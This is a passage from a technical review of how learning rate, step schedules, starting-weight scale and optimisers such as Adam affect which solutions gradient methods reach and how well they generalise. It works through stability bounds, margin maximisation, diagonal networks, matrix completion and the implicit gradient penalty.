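Much of this survives without the special algebra of the squared loss. Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, start from the distance between the current weights θₖ and an arbitrary comparison point z. One step changes the squared distance by an amount that depends on the gradient. If the loss is convex, the gradient at θₖ bounds the difference L(θₖ) − L(z). Adding up these changes over k steps, for any η no larger than the inverse of the maximum curvature, gives

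L(θₖ) − L(z) ≤ (‖θ₀ − z‖² − ‖θₖ − z‖²) / (2ηk)

The solution of a ridge problem satisfies an inequality of the same form, with α in place of 1/(ηk). If the learning rate varies, the sum of the step sizes replaces ηk, so the bound depends on the individual rates only through their sum. For example, a run with 500 steps at 0.15 and 500 at 0.05 has the same bound as one with 1,000 steps at 0.1.

The resemblance to ridge is looser here than in linear regression. Wu and colleagues use an inequality of this kind to show that the stopped weights and the ridge weights at α = 1/(ηk) point in directions at most 45° apart, and that the ratio of their lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415. Two classifiers 45° apart can disagree on many examples. Wu and colleagues also construct a logistic regression problem with two training examples in which the distance between the two paths grows without limit, whatever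 α one pairs with each step.

### Stability: a bound on memorising

The stability argument that Zhao presents concerns how much any single training example can influence the weights a run reaches, and its bound depends on the same sum as the comparison with ridge. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, call a training algorithm ε-uniformly stable if replacing one training example changes the expected loss on any given input by at most ε. They prove that the expected gap between training and test loss is then at most ε.

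To bound ε for SGD, they track how far apart the weights of the two runs, one on each dataset, can drift. Let G be the largest possible gradient norm. At most steps both runs draw a shared example. If the loss is convex and η is at most 2 divided by the maximum curvature, such a step cannot push the two sets of weights further apart. With probability 1/n a step draws the example that differs, and then it can add up to 2ηG to the distance. The expected distance after k steps is at most (2G/n) times the sum of the step sizes. The loss changes by at most G per unit of distance, so

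ε ≤ (2G²/n) Σ ηₜ

For SGD that uses one example per step, an epoch has n steps and the bound after E epochs is 2G²ηE. The paper recommends models that SGD can fit in a short training time, which hardly favours low rates. If a rate ten times lower needs ten times as many steps to reach the same fit, the bound is unchanged.

A good model needs a low training loss as well as a small generalisation gap. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (Lei, Wang and Yuan, 2026) splits the excess test loss into the generalisation gap and the optimisation error, which is how far the training loss still is from its target. Short training keeps the gap small but leaves the optimisation error large. Step sizes that balance the two give an excess loss of order 1/√n, the best possible rate for convex problems of this kind. The paper also settles a conjecture by Hardt and colleagues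 that momentum might harm generalisation. For smooth convex losses, momentum m can weaken the stability bound by a constant factor of order (1 − m)^(−3/2), about 32 for m = 0.9, but it does not make training unstable.

The first step of the proof fails for neural networks because their losses are not convex. A step on a shared example can multiply the distance between the two runs by up to 1 + ηβ, where β is the maximum curvature, and k such steps can multiply it by about e^(βηk). At a curvature of 20 and a training time ηk of 1, that is a factor of nearly 500 million. Hardt and colleagues limit this growth by letting the learning rate decay. The two runs are identical until they first draw the example that differs, which usually takes a large part of an epoch, and by then the steps are small. Their guarantee covers a number of steps that grows as nᶜ, with c slightly above 1. If c were 1.1,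 then 50,000 examples would allow about 147,000 steps, or three epochs, whereas image classifiers often train for a hundred or more.

The random-label experiment shows that tightening the constants would not be enough, because a bound that depends only on n, the step sizes and worst-case constants is the same for real and random labels. Bounds that depend on the actual data could do better, and Lei and colleagues cite recent stability results of this kind for neural networks.

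### Decaying rates and smooth functions

The learning rate can also limit how sharply a network's output responds to its input. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most that its output can change per unit of change in the input, so a network with a small one cannot swing wildly between training points. Sung, Kratsios and Forman (2025), in *Guiding Two-Layer Neural Network Lipschitzness via Gradient Descent Learning Rate Constraints*, prove a bound for networks with one hidden layer that holds without any assumption of convexity. They cap the learning rate at each step, with a cap that depends on the data and the current weights and that eventually decays. Each update can then move a layer's weights by only a limited amount. Adding up the updates limits the size of both layers, and the product of the two sizes limits the Lipschitz constant. With high probability it is at most of order

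(√p + √d + S/N)²

where p is the number of hidden units, d the number of inputs, N the number of examples and S the running total of the cap.

Once more the bound depends on a total. And a decaying rate can keep that total finite for ever, which makes the schedule a form of early stopping even if the training script never stops. In the linear example, let η start at 0.1 and shrink by 1% every step. The step sizes then add up to 10, however long the run lasts, and it will never fit more than about 9.5% of the weak direction. (A finite total is no guarantee of restraint. The networks that memorised random labels also had geometrically decaying rates.)

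The result is a weak explanation of why real networks generalise. The bound on the slope is at least p even before the first update, so it allows slopes of 250 or more for the 250 hidden units in one of Sung and colleagues' experiments. The function to be learned there was sin x, whose slope never exceeds 1. Their bound on the generalisation gap shrinks only as N^(−1/d), where N is the number of examples and d the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 examples and 3,072 input values per image, that factor is still 0.996. The experiments are small, with 100 training steps on functions of one variable, and the findings are mixed. The paper reports a clearly smaller and less variable Lipschitz constant with decay, but it also concludes that networks trained at a constant rate were about as regular. Both runs started at the same rate and took the same number of steps, so the decayed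 run also covered less training time.

### What carries over to networks

One part of the argument needs no convexity at all. If η is no larger than the inverse of the maximum curvature, each full-batch step lowers the loss by at least (η/2)‖∇L‖². Combining this with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that k steps move the weights by at most

√(2ηk · (L(θ₀) − L(θₖ)))

A ten-class classifier that starts at chance has a cross-entropy of about 2.3. Its weights can move at most 2.1 from their starting point by a training time ηk (the learning rate times the number of steps) of 1, 6.8 by a training time of 10 and 21 by 100. A low learning rate with a fixed number of steps therefore does keep a network near its starting point, as intuition suggests.

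However, staying close to the start is less useful in a network than in linear regression. The linear regression started from zero, so staying close kept the weights small and the function simple. A network starts from random weights, and the inequality for convex losses is stated in terms of distance from θ₀, not zero. Staying close helps if the starting point is good, as with pre-trained weights, but it can be harmful with random weights, as the low-rate runs of Das and colleagues showed.

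The order of learning also changes. In linear regression the eigendirections are fixed and each is learned at its own constant rate, so a stopping time separates strong directions from weak ones. In a network, the curvature changes as the weights move. A minimal example is a network whose output is the product of two weights, u and v, trained towards a target of 1 with loss ½(uv − 1)² and both weights starting at 0.01. Under gradient flow, uv is only 0.005 at time 2, reaches one half at about 4.6 and is above 0.99 by time 7. Moving the stopping time from 2 to 7 therefore changes the result from almost nothing learned to almost everything learned, with no gradual trade between signal and noise. Networks with many weights learn many components at different times, so stopping can still select among them, but no formula like λ/(λ + α) describes the selection.

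One prediction does carry over. A benefit due to early stopping should vanish when the slow run gets enough extra steps, or when the fast run stops at the same training loss. In the synthetic comparison by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, the benefit vanished when training loss was matched. The networks of Das and colleagues had already fitted their training images, and thousands of extra epochs left the spread in their test accuracy almost unchanged, so early stopping does not explain the low rate's effect on them.

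## Small steps run to convergence: which solution gradient flow picks

Once a slow run has trained to convergence, early stopping cannot explain any regularisation. Training can still have a regularising effect, because an overparameterised model has many perfect fits and training reaches only one of them. In simple models, we can calculate which one and check whether it depends on the learning rate.

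### Linear regression: one answer for every stable rate

In linear regression with more features than examples, many weight vectors can satisfy Xw = y exactly. The gradient of the loss, Xᵀ(Xw − y)/n, is always a weighted sum of the training inputs, which are the rows of X. A run that starts from w = 0 can therefore only reach weighted sums of the training inputs.

Suppose that the run converges to a perfect fit w, and let u be any other perfect fit. Then X(u − w) = 0, which means that u − w is perpendicular to every training input and hence to w. By Pythagoras,

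‖u‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖u − w‖²

so every other perfect fit is longer than w. Gradient descent from zero ends at the fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm, the ordinary length of a vector.

In this argument, the learning rate matters only for whether the run converges. Each step multiplies the remaining distance along an eigendirection by (1 − ηλ), so a run at any rate below 2 divided by the largest curvature converges to the same final weights. In the lecture notes *Implicit Regularization*, Sutherland (2023) proves this by a different route and also covers other starting points. A run that starts elsewhere ends at the perfect fit nearest to its start, because no update changes the part of the weights perpendicular to all the inputs.

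The equation w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 from the first section illustrates this. With loss ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 1)², the curvature along the input (1, 2) is 5, so rates below 0.4 are stable. At η = 0.01, each step cuts the error by 5%. At η = 0.39, each step also leaves 95% of the error but flips its sign, so the run alternates between the two sides of the solution. At η = 0.2, it reaches the solution in one step. All three runs end at (0.2, 0.4). Starting from (0, 1) instead moves the endpoint to (−0.2, 0.6), again at any stable rate, and changes the prediction for the new input (2, 1) from 0.8 to 0.2.

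The same holds for SGD if it reaches zero loss, because the gradient on a batch is also a weighted sum of training inputs.

### Classification: the largest margin, approached very slowly

In logistic regression on separable data, which some weight vector classifies perfectly, only the direction of the ever-growing weights can converge. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after k steps the weights are

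wₖ = v ln k + ρₖ

where v is the shortest vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Its direction is the one with the largest margin. The remainder ρₖ stays bounded for almost all datasets, so v ln k eventually dominates. The theorem holds from any starting point and for any learning rate below a stability limit.

This happens because the loss has an exponential tail. An example with a large margin m contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e⁻ᵐ. If two examples have margins of 10 and 12, the closer one has about 7 times as much influence. Once the weights double, the margins are 20 and 24 and the ratio is about 55. Eventually only the examples closest to the boundary matter, and the weights grow as a positive combination of those inputs alone, which is the condition the maximum-margin classifier satisfies. Losses with much heavier tails do not have this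 effect.

The learning rate appears only in the remainder. When the closest examples span the data, each of them has a margin of ln(ηk/aᵢ) after many steps, where η is the learning rate, k is the number of steps and aᵢ is a constant that depends on the data. The rate and the number of steps again matter only through their product. After the same number of steps, a run at a tenth of the rate has margins that are lower by ln 10 ≈ 2.3.

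Convergence to the maximum-margin direction is extremely slow. The training loss falls as 1/k after k steps, but the distance to that direction falls only as 1/ln k, so halving it means squaring the number of steps, say from a thousand to a million. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this is why it can help to continue training after a network has fitted its data. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with SGD at a constant rate. Its validation error was 12.4% at epoch 50, 9.1% at epoch 400 and 8.9% at epoch 4,000, while its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. By epoch 400 the network misclassified only 0.07% of its training images. Nearly all the improvement therefore came before the fit was perfect, and a growing margin afterwards can account for at most about 0.2 points.

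### Networks whose output scales with their weights

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the result to homogeneous networks, which are a large class. A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its parameters by any c > 0 multiplies its output by cᴸ. Networks of ReLU units (which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise) are homogeneous if they have no bias terms (constants added to a unit's input), and L is the number of layers. Doubling every weight in a three-layer network of this kind multiplies its output and margins by 8 without changing any classification. To compare networks fairly, Lyu and Li therefore divide the smallest margin on the training set by ‖θ‖ᴸ.

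They prove that once the training loss is low enough to guarantee 100% training accuracy, a smoothed version of this normalised margin never falls. The difference between the smoothed and exact margins goes to zero as the weights grow. Any direction in which the weights settle satisfies the first-order conditions for maximising the margin.

This is weaker than the linear result. A maximum must satisfy the first-order conditions, but other points can too, just as a point with zero slope in calculus need not be a maximum. A network may therefore converge to a direction whose margin is not the largest, and Lyu and Li note that such examples are easy to construct. The proof for gradient descent with finite steps also requires a smooth network, so for ReLU networks the result covers only gradient flow.

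The weight norm grows as (ln T)^(1/L), where T is the sum of the step sizes, so a small η delays the effect without changing it. The delay can be long. In an experiment on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, SGD at a constant rate of 0.01 had reached a normalised margin of only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. A schedule that raised the rate as the loss fell reached about 0.0012, almost seven times as much. If a larger margin is the benefit, a low constant rate is a poor way to get it.

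### The size of the starting weights

With a squared loss, the starting point never stops mattering, and in a network it can change the kind of solution as well as its position. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked this out for a diagonal linear network, a model that computes an ordinary linear function but builds each coefficient from two weights:

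βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ²

All the weights start at the same size δ, so every coefficient starts at zero. Let gᵢ be the slope of the loss with respect to βᵢ. The slope with respect to uᵢ is then 2uᵢgᵢ, and under gradient flow uᵢ grows or shrinks by a percentage that depends on gᵢ but not on uᵢ. The weight vᵢ changes by the opposite percentage. Adding up these changes over the whole run gives

βᵢ = δ²(e^(zᵢ) − e^(−zᵢ))

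where the vector z is a weighted sum of the training inputs, as w was in linear regression.

If δ is large, a small z is enough to fit the data. For small z the expression in brackets is close to 2zᵢ, so β is nearly a weighted sum of the inputs, and the run ends near the minimum-ℓ2 fit. If δ is tiny, z has to become large, and the exponential turns modest differences between the entries of z into huge differences between the coefficients. One or a few coefficients then account for almost all of the prediction. As δ goes to zero, the run's endpoint approaches the fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm (the sum of the coefficients' absolute values), which tends to have many coefficients equal to zero.

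For the equation β₁ + 2β₂ = 1, the minimum-ℓ2 fit is (0.2, 0.4) and the minimum-ℓ1 fit is (0, 0.5). The formula gives these fits between the two.

| Starting size δ | β₁ | β₂ | Prediction for the input (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.199 | 0.400 | 0.799 |
| 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.467 | 0.600 |
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.496 | 0.511 |

Woodworth and colleagues give the exact penalty that the final weights minimise among all perfect fits. It is the sum over coefficients of δ²q(βᵢ/δ²), with

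q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2)

For small z this is close to z²/4, and for large z it grows like |z| ln|z|. The learning rate does not appear, because the derivation follows gradient flow.

Getting close to the ℓ1 limit can require an extremely small start. If the training input is (1.9, 2) instead of (1, 2), the minimum-ℓ1 fit is still (0, 0.5), but starting from δ = 0.01 gives (0.205, 0.306). Bringing β₁ below 1% of β₂ requires a δ of about 10⁻²⁰. Woodworth and colleagues prove that two-layer networks of this type can need an exponentially small start, while a polynomially small one is enough with three or more layers. A tiny start also makes training slower, because the gradient vanishes at zero weights and the time needed to move away from them grows with ln(1/δ). A low learning rate multiplies the number of steps this takes.

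The difference can determine whether a model generalises. If only r of d coefficients are non-zero, the minimum-ℓ1 fit needs on the order of r ln d examples, while the minimum-ℓ2 fit needs on the order of d. For r = 5 and d = 1,000, ignoring constants, that is about 35 examples against 1,000. The ℓ1 advantage relies on this sparsity, which is absent when every coefficient contributes a little.

In linear regression, gradient flow ends at the perfect fit whose weights are nearest to the start. This does not hold in the diagonal network. Woodworth and colleagues calculated the penalty that choosing the nearest fit would imply, and found that it approaches the ℓ1 norm much faster as δ shrinks than the penalty gradient flow actually minimises. Even in a model this simple, closeness in weight space is only a rough guide to what a slow run will find.

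Nonlinear networks show a similar change with the scale of their starting weights. Large starting weights barely change in relative terms, and the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features, which theorists call the kernel regime. With small starting weights, the features change during training. In the experiments of Woodworth and colleagues, standard initialisations were at the boundary between the two regimes. In the low-learning-rate results of Das and colleagues, the smallest starting weights gave the best test accuracy, which fits this pattern, though normalisation layers complicate the comparison.

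### Matrices: small norm or low rank?

Matrix completion means filling in the missing entries of a table from the known ones. The table can be modelled as a product of two matrices, W = W₂W₁, both trained by gradient descent on the known entries. This is a two-layer linear network. Many tables fit the known entries perfectly. The one with the smallest Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) has zeros for all the missing entries, which is useless as a prediction. Gradient descent from small weights predicts the missing entries much better when the true table has low rank, meaning that all its rows are combinations of a few patterns.

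Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that, with a small enough learning rate and a start close enough to zero, gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm among those that fit the data perfectly. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches space along its main directions, and minimising it tends to give low rank. As expected, in experiments by Woodworth and colleagues, training nearly minimised the nuclear norm from a small start but shifted towards minimising the Frobenius norm from a large one. Which norm is minimised depends on σ√k, where σ is the scale of the network's initial output and k is its inner width, so a very wide network can behave as though it started large even if its output starts near zero.

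The conjecture turned out to be false in general. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) already found that, with few known entries, factorisations recovered low-rank matrices better than minimising the nuclear norm did, and proposed that no norm describes the bias. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, proved this with a two-by-two table in which only the top-left entry x is missing:

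| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | x | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 |

Among the matrices W that fit the known entries perfectly, every common norm, including the nuclear norm, is smallest when the unknown entry x is 0. But gradient flow from a balanced start, in which the layers match in size, cannot change the sign of W's determinant. For random starts, the determinant is positive with probability at least one half. A perfect fit has determinant 0·x − 1·1 = −1, so a run that starts with a positive determinant can only approach a fit, and only if x grows. When the bottom-right entry has fallen to 0.01 and the other two known entries are close to 1, x has to be at least about 100 to keep the determinant positive. As the loss goes to zero, x and every norm of W go to infinity, while W gets ever closer to a matrix of rank 1.

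Razin and Cohen conclude that low rank describes this bias better than a small norm. The example also shows that implicit regularisation does not always keep predictions small, since training with infinitely small steps and tiny starting weights produces a prediction that grows without limit.

### What a smaller step contributes

None of these solutions gets its properties from a low learning rate. The exponential tail of the loss leads to the largest margin. Writing each coefficient as a difference of squares makes an ℓ1 preference possible, and the starting scale determines how strong that preference is. A small η matters because it keeps gradient descent close to the gradient-flow path that the theorems describe. In linear and logistic regression, gradient descent doesn't need to stay close to that path, since every stable rate leads to the same solution.

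Finite steps can change which solution training reaches in models that multiply weights together, such as the two-weight network of Beneventano and Woodworth. According to *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026), earlier theory shows that large steps in these networks can improve SGD on sparse problems while harming full-batch gradient descent. A low learning rate therefore ends closer to the solution gradient flow picks, whether or not that solution suits the data. If the starting scale is large and the true solution is sparse, a low-rate run will find a poor fit.

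These results only partly carry over to practice. Rudoler and colleagues point out that much of the theory concerns shallow or linear models, and gradient flow or full-batch descent, which practitioners seldom use.

### When no penalty describes the bias

There is not always a useful function R of the weights such that gradient flow ends at the perfect fit with the smallest R. Vardi and Shamir (2020) proved in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* that no such function exists even for a single ReLU neuron trained from zero.

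Their proof uses three training examples with inputs (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ) and targets 16, 18 and 0. The weights (5, −1, s) fit all three perfectly for any s ≤ 0, whatever the value of γ, because the ReLU turns any negative sum into the required zero. But γ affects the value of s that training reaches. While the third input still activates the neuron, the gradient pushes s below zero, and s stops moving once the neuron outputs zero on that input. The final s is 0 for γ = 0, about −0.04 for γ = 1, about −0.11 for γ = 2 and about −0.21 for γ = 5.

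All four datasets have the same set of perfect fits, but training ends at a different one for each dataset. For a penalty R to correctly predict where each run ends, it would have to be equally small at all four endpoints. Rotating and rescaling the data extends this equality to the whole space, so R has to be constant everywhere except possibly at zero, and a constant penalty can't favour one fit over another.

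Although an exact description fails, "roughly the smallest ℓ2 norm" is a good approximation. Vardi and Shamir also show that the neuron's final weights are at most twice as long as the shortest perfect fit, because gradient flow on such a neuron never increases the weights' distance to any perfect fit. Starting from zero, the weights therefore end no farther from the shortest fit than that fit's own length, and the triangle inequality gives the factor of two. In the example, the final weights are less than 0.1% longer than the shortest ones, even at γ = 5.

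Adding an output weight a, so that the neuron computes a·ReLU(w·x), brings back one exact preference. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved that gradient flow keeps the difference between the squared norms of successive layers constant. If the weights start tiny, the magnitudes of a and w therefore end up nearly equal. This preference is weak, because balanced layers need not have small weights or compute a simple function. Vardi and Shamir argue that no function of the weights can express any preference beyond this balance, but they rely on an assumption that they checked only by simulation, at a learning rate of 0.00001.

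In *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?*, Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020) constructed convex learning problems in which no fixed regulariser explains how well SGD generalises. They also constructed one in which even a broad class of regularisers that may depend on the data distribution fails to explain it. These problems may be unlike real data, but they show that SGD can generalise well without minimising a hidden penalty of these kinds.

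Given these results, the method of Rudoler and colleagues can still estimate a penalty that matches one trained network on one dataset, but the same formula is not guaranteed to describe another network or dataset.

### Adam, where the schedule matters

Most large networks are trained with Adam or a variant of it. Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so each parameter has its own effective step size. With Adam, a low learning rate can change which solution training approaches.

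If gradients change slowly, the two averages track the current gradient g, and their ratio is close to g/|g|, the sign of g. All parameters then move by the same amount. On the equation w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, a run from zero that follows only the signs moves along (1, 1) and ends at (⅓, ⅓), whereas gradient descent ends at (0.2, 0.4). The point (⅓, ⅓) is the perfect fit with the smallest ℓ∞ norm, meaning that its largest weight in absolute value is as small as possible. In classification the counterpart is the ℓ∞ margin, which is measured after dividing the weights by the largest of them rather than by their length.

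Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, ask when Adam behaves like this. They study homogeneous networks of order L, such as ReLU or linear networks with L layers, and a learning rate that changes with training time as tᵅ, where α is the exponent of the schedule, not a ridge penalty. They find two thresholds for α, 1/L − 1 and 1/L − 1/2.

Below the lower threshold, Adam's limiting direction satisfies the first-order conditions for maximising the ℓ∞ margin. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) had already shown this for smooth networks. The weights grow slowly enough that the gradient decays more slowly than the contribution of past gradients to Adam's averages, so the averages stay up to date and the sign approximation holds.

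Above the lower threshold, the learning rate is high enough to reduce the loss faster than Adam's memory of past gradients fades. Older, larger gradients then keep the denominator of Adam's update large, which slows the decrease. The loss settles into a decay whose speed depends on Adam's memory parameter β₂ and, to leading order, not on the learning rate schedule. For the common value β₂ = 0.999, the loss takes about 4,600 steps to fall tenfold.

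Let ζ be the amount by which α exceeds the lower threshold. After correcting for the fading memory, a gradient from time s adds to the average of squares roughly in proportion to s^(−2ζ). If ζ is at most ½, the sum of these contributions grows without limit, and the early ones eventually become negligible. If ζ is above ½, the sum is finite and the early gradients keep a permanent share of it. The denominators then settle into a fixed pattern across parameters, which depends on how training began. After that, Adam acts like gradient descent with momentum and a fixed multiplier for each parameter, and it maximises an ℓ2 margin weighted by those multipliers. Two runs on the same data from different starts can therefore have different multipliers and end in different directions.

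For a network of three layers, the thresholds are −⅔ and −⅙.

| Schedule | Rate after a million steps, as a share of the initial rate | What Adam maximises at depth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| t^(−0.7) | 0.006% | ℓ∞ margin |
| t^(−0.5) | 0.1% | ℓ∞ margin, under an extra condition on the gradient |
| t^(−0.3) | 1.6% | ℓ∞ margin, under the same condition |
| t^(−0.1) | 25% | ℓ2 margin with weights that depend on the run |
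| Constant | 100% | ℓ2 margin with weights that depend on the run |

The extra condition is that the gradient settles in a direction with no zero entries. Whether the ℓ∞ result holds without it remains open.

A constant rate is above the upper threshold whenever L exceeds 2, however low the rate is. Cutting it from 0.001 to 0.00001 does not bring Adam any closer to the ℓ∞ margin in the limit, which depends on how quickly the rate decays. A t^(−0.7) schedule also differs from the geometric schedules that amount to early stopping, because its steps add up to infinity and the run never halts.

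In the fast regime, Gronich and Vardi prove a stronger negative result than the lack of an ℓ∞ preference. For linear networks with one unit per layer, any function of the weights that described which solution gradient flow picks in every run would have to be constant. For wider linear networks, they prove the same for convex functions, which include all squared norms. In these networks the starting point alone can change the outcome on a fixed dataset, whereas the variation in Vardi and Shamir's neuron comes from the data.

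The analysis assumes that time is continuous, that every step uses the whole training set, that the loss goes to zero, and that the network fits the data with a margin that stays above some positive level. It also sets to zero the small constant ε that Adam adds to its denominator, which in practice is often 10⁻⁸. In a long enough run, a nonzero ε would outweigh the shrinking gradients and make Adam behave much like plain gradient descent, which favours a large ℓ2 margin.

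Gronich and Vardi tested the predictions on three-layer ReLU networks that classified 1,024 MNIST images as even or odd digits. With ε = 0 and very small starting weights, they trained until the loss reached 10⁻²⁰. The t^(−0.7) schedule gave the largest ℓ∞ margin, followed by the two intermediate schedules. The two fast schedules had small margins that were still falling. With ε = 10⁻⁸ and ordinary starting weights the order was the same, although the ℓ∞ margins of the more strongly decaying schedules fell late in training as ε began to matter. These results support the claim that a decaying rate changes which solution Adam tends towards, but they don't show whether favouring a large ℓ∞ margin improves accuracy on new images.

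## The gradient penalty that larger steps add

Gradient descent follows the gradient-flow path exactly only when the learning rate is infinitely small. At any usable rate, each step lands slightly off that path. Barrett and Dherin (2020) showed in *Implicit Gradient Regularization* that, to a first approximation, these errors add up to a penalty on steep regions of the loss, with a strength proportional to the learning rate. If this penalty is what helps a network generalise, a low learning rate regularises less than a high one.

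### Deriving the penalty

Suppose that gradient descent and gradient flow both start at θ. Let g be the gradient there and H the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. One step of gradient descent goes to θ − ηg. Gradient flow over the same training time η ends at

θ − ηg + (η²/2)Hg + terms of order η³

The extra term appears because the slope changes along the step. In a bowl-shaped loss the slope gets gentler on the way down, so gradient flow moves slightly less far than the step.

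Backward error analysis, a technique from the numerical solution of differential equations, looks for a different loss whose gradient flow does pass through the point that the step reaches. Call this loss L + ηR, where R is unknown. Its gradient flow ends at

θ − ηg − η²∇R + (η²/2)Hg + terms of order η³

This agrees with the step up to order η² if ∇R = ½Hg. The gradient of ‖g‖² is 2Hg, so R must be ¼‖∇L‖², and the modified loss is

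L̃ = L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

*Learning the identity* (2026), a case study of which solutions SGD selects, derives the formula in this way. Barrett and Dherin derive it through a longer expansion that also gives the higher-order terms. The correction reduces gradient flow's error in approximating one step from order η² to order η³. For the one-parameter loss ½w² at η = 0.1, a step multiplies w by 0.9, gradient flow multiplies it by 0.9048, and gradient flow on the modified loss multiplies it by 0.9003.

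Every step still follows −∇L exactly, so the update rule contains no penalty term. The modified loss only describes the path of these finite steps as a smooth curve.

Barrett and Dherin say that the strength of the penalty grows with the number of parameters, P, as well as with η. This is partly because they write the penalty as ηP/4 times the mean of the squared gradient entries. The mean divides by P, so P cancels. In support of their choice, they report that test accuracy rose with ηP/4 in their experiments, but larger networks could also do better for other reasons.

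### What the penalty cannot do

The gradient is zero at any minimum of L, so the penalty is zero there too, and it is never negative nearby. Every local minimum of L is therefore also a local minimum of L̃, and Barrett and Dherin prove that the two losses share all their perfect fits. So the penalty cannot push a run out of a poor local minimum or make a network fit the training data less well. It can only change the path a run takes, and so which perfect fit it reaches.

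In linear regression, the gradient penalty multiplies the curvature λ along each eigendirection by (1 + ηλ/2), where η is the learning rate. This speeds up training most in directions of high curvature, but the run still ends at the perfect fit nearest to its start, as it does at every stable learning rate.

The penalty also has most of its effect early in training, because the squared gradient shrinks as the loss falls. Barrett and Dherin expect it to be most useful at the start and to matter less once a run has reached a flat region. If they are right, a run that starts at a high rate and later switches to a low one keeps most of the benefit, but a run that uses a low rate throughout never gets it.

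### Two weights worked through

The two-weight network from the early-stopping example, with its weights now called a and b, is small enough that we can calculate every training step. It multiplies its input by ab. Its error is r = ab − 1, and its loss is ½r². The perfect fits are the pairs with ab = 1, which form a curve. At any point on this curve, the sharpness, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most, equals a² + b². No fit is flatter than a = b = 1, where the sharpness is 2.

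The slope with respect to a is rb, and the slope with respect to b is ra. One step gives

a′ = a − ηrb and b′ = b − ηra

Squaring and subtracting cancels the cross terms and leaves

a′² − b′² = (1 − η²r²)(a² − b²)

The result of Du and colleagues implies that a² − b² stays constant under gradient flow. A finite step shrinks it, as long as ηr is neither zero nor too large. Gradient flow on the modified loss L̃ produces the same shrinkage. The squared gradient is r²(a² + b²), so a² − b² decays at the rate ηr², which multiplies it by about 1 − η²r² over the training time of one step.

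At the starting point (a, b) = (2, 0.1), r = −0.8 and a² − b² = 3.99. Gradient flow keeps this difference constant and ends where ab = 1. Since (a² + b²)² = (a² − b²)² + 4(ab)², it ends with a² + b² = √(3.99² + 4) ≈ 4.46. Gradient descent with η = 0.4 reduces the difference to 3.58 after one step, 3.44 after two and 3.33 at the end, so it ends with a² + b² ≈ 3.88.

| Learning rate | Gradient descent ends at a² + b² | Gradient flow on the modified loss ends at a² + b² | Steps until the error is below 0.01 |
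|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.46 | 4.46 | about 100 |
| 0.1 | 4.43 | 4.44 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 4.37 | 4.42 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 3.88 | 4.40 | 9 |

At small rates the effect is proportional to η. Each step removes a share η²r² of the difference. At a tenth of the rate, that share is a hundredth as large, but the run takes about ten times as many steps, so the total removed is about a tenth as large. At η = 0.01 the result is within 0.003 of gradient flow.

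At η = 0.4, gradient descent moved the weights to a flatter fit than the gradient-flow solution, although it could have settled at that solution. The curvature there is 4.46, which is below the limit of 2/η = 5.

Beneventano and Woodworth prove these properties for a wider version of the model, in which a and b are vectors. For rates below a limit (about 0.446 for the starting weights used here), the difference between the squares of each pair of weights ends smaller than it began but never reaches zero. They also find a trade-off between speed and regularisation, because the reduction depends on η² times the sum of the squared errors over the run, so a run whose error shrinks more slowly is regularised more. In the table, the run at η = 0.4 takes three times as many steps as the run at 0.2 because its error keeps changing sign.

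None of this changes what the model predicts, because every perfect fit has ab = 1 and so computes the same function, as Beneventano and Woodworth point out. Flatness could still matter in a larger network, where different perfect fits predict different things, but the two-weight model is not evidence that it does. Barrett and Dherin studied the same model with a target of 0.6 and found that high rates and an explicit gradient penalty both led to flatter fits. They also reported a lower test error with the explicit penalty, on an input of 0.5 with a target of 0.6. But any run that had fitted its training example would have ab = 0.6 and would predict 0.3 for that input, however flat its minimum, so the improvement cannot come from choosing a flatter perfect fit.

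### The version for small batches

Most networks train on batches, and the batch version of the penalty is larger. Smith and colleagues derived it for SGD that goes through the shuffled training set once per epoch. To second order in η, the movement over an epoch includes one term for every pair of batches, namely the Hessian of the later batch times the gradient of the earlier one. Any two batches are equally likely to come in either order, so on average the sum is half of what it would be if both orders counted. Gradient flow over the same training time produces the same half-sum, plus a term that pairs each batch with itself. SGD lacks these self-pairs. The missing terms are again gradients of squared gradient norms, and they give

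L̃ = L + (η/4) × the average over batches of ‖∇L_batch‖²

The average squared norm of the batch gradients equals the squared norm of the full gradient plus the average squared norm of the gradient noise, so the penalty has two parts. The first, (η/4)‖∇L‖², is also present in full-batch gradient descent. The second comes from the noise. For random batches of size b, it is very nearly ηΓ/(4b), where Γ is the average squared distance between the gradient of a single example and the full gradient. With a batch size of 32, this is ηΓ/128.

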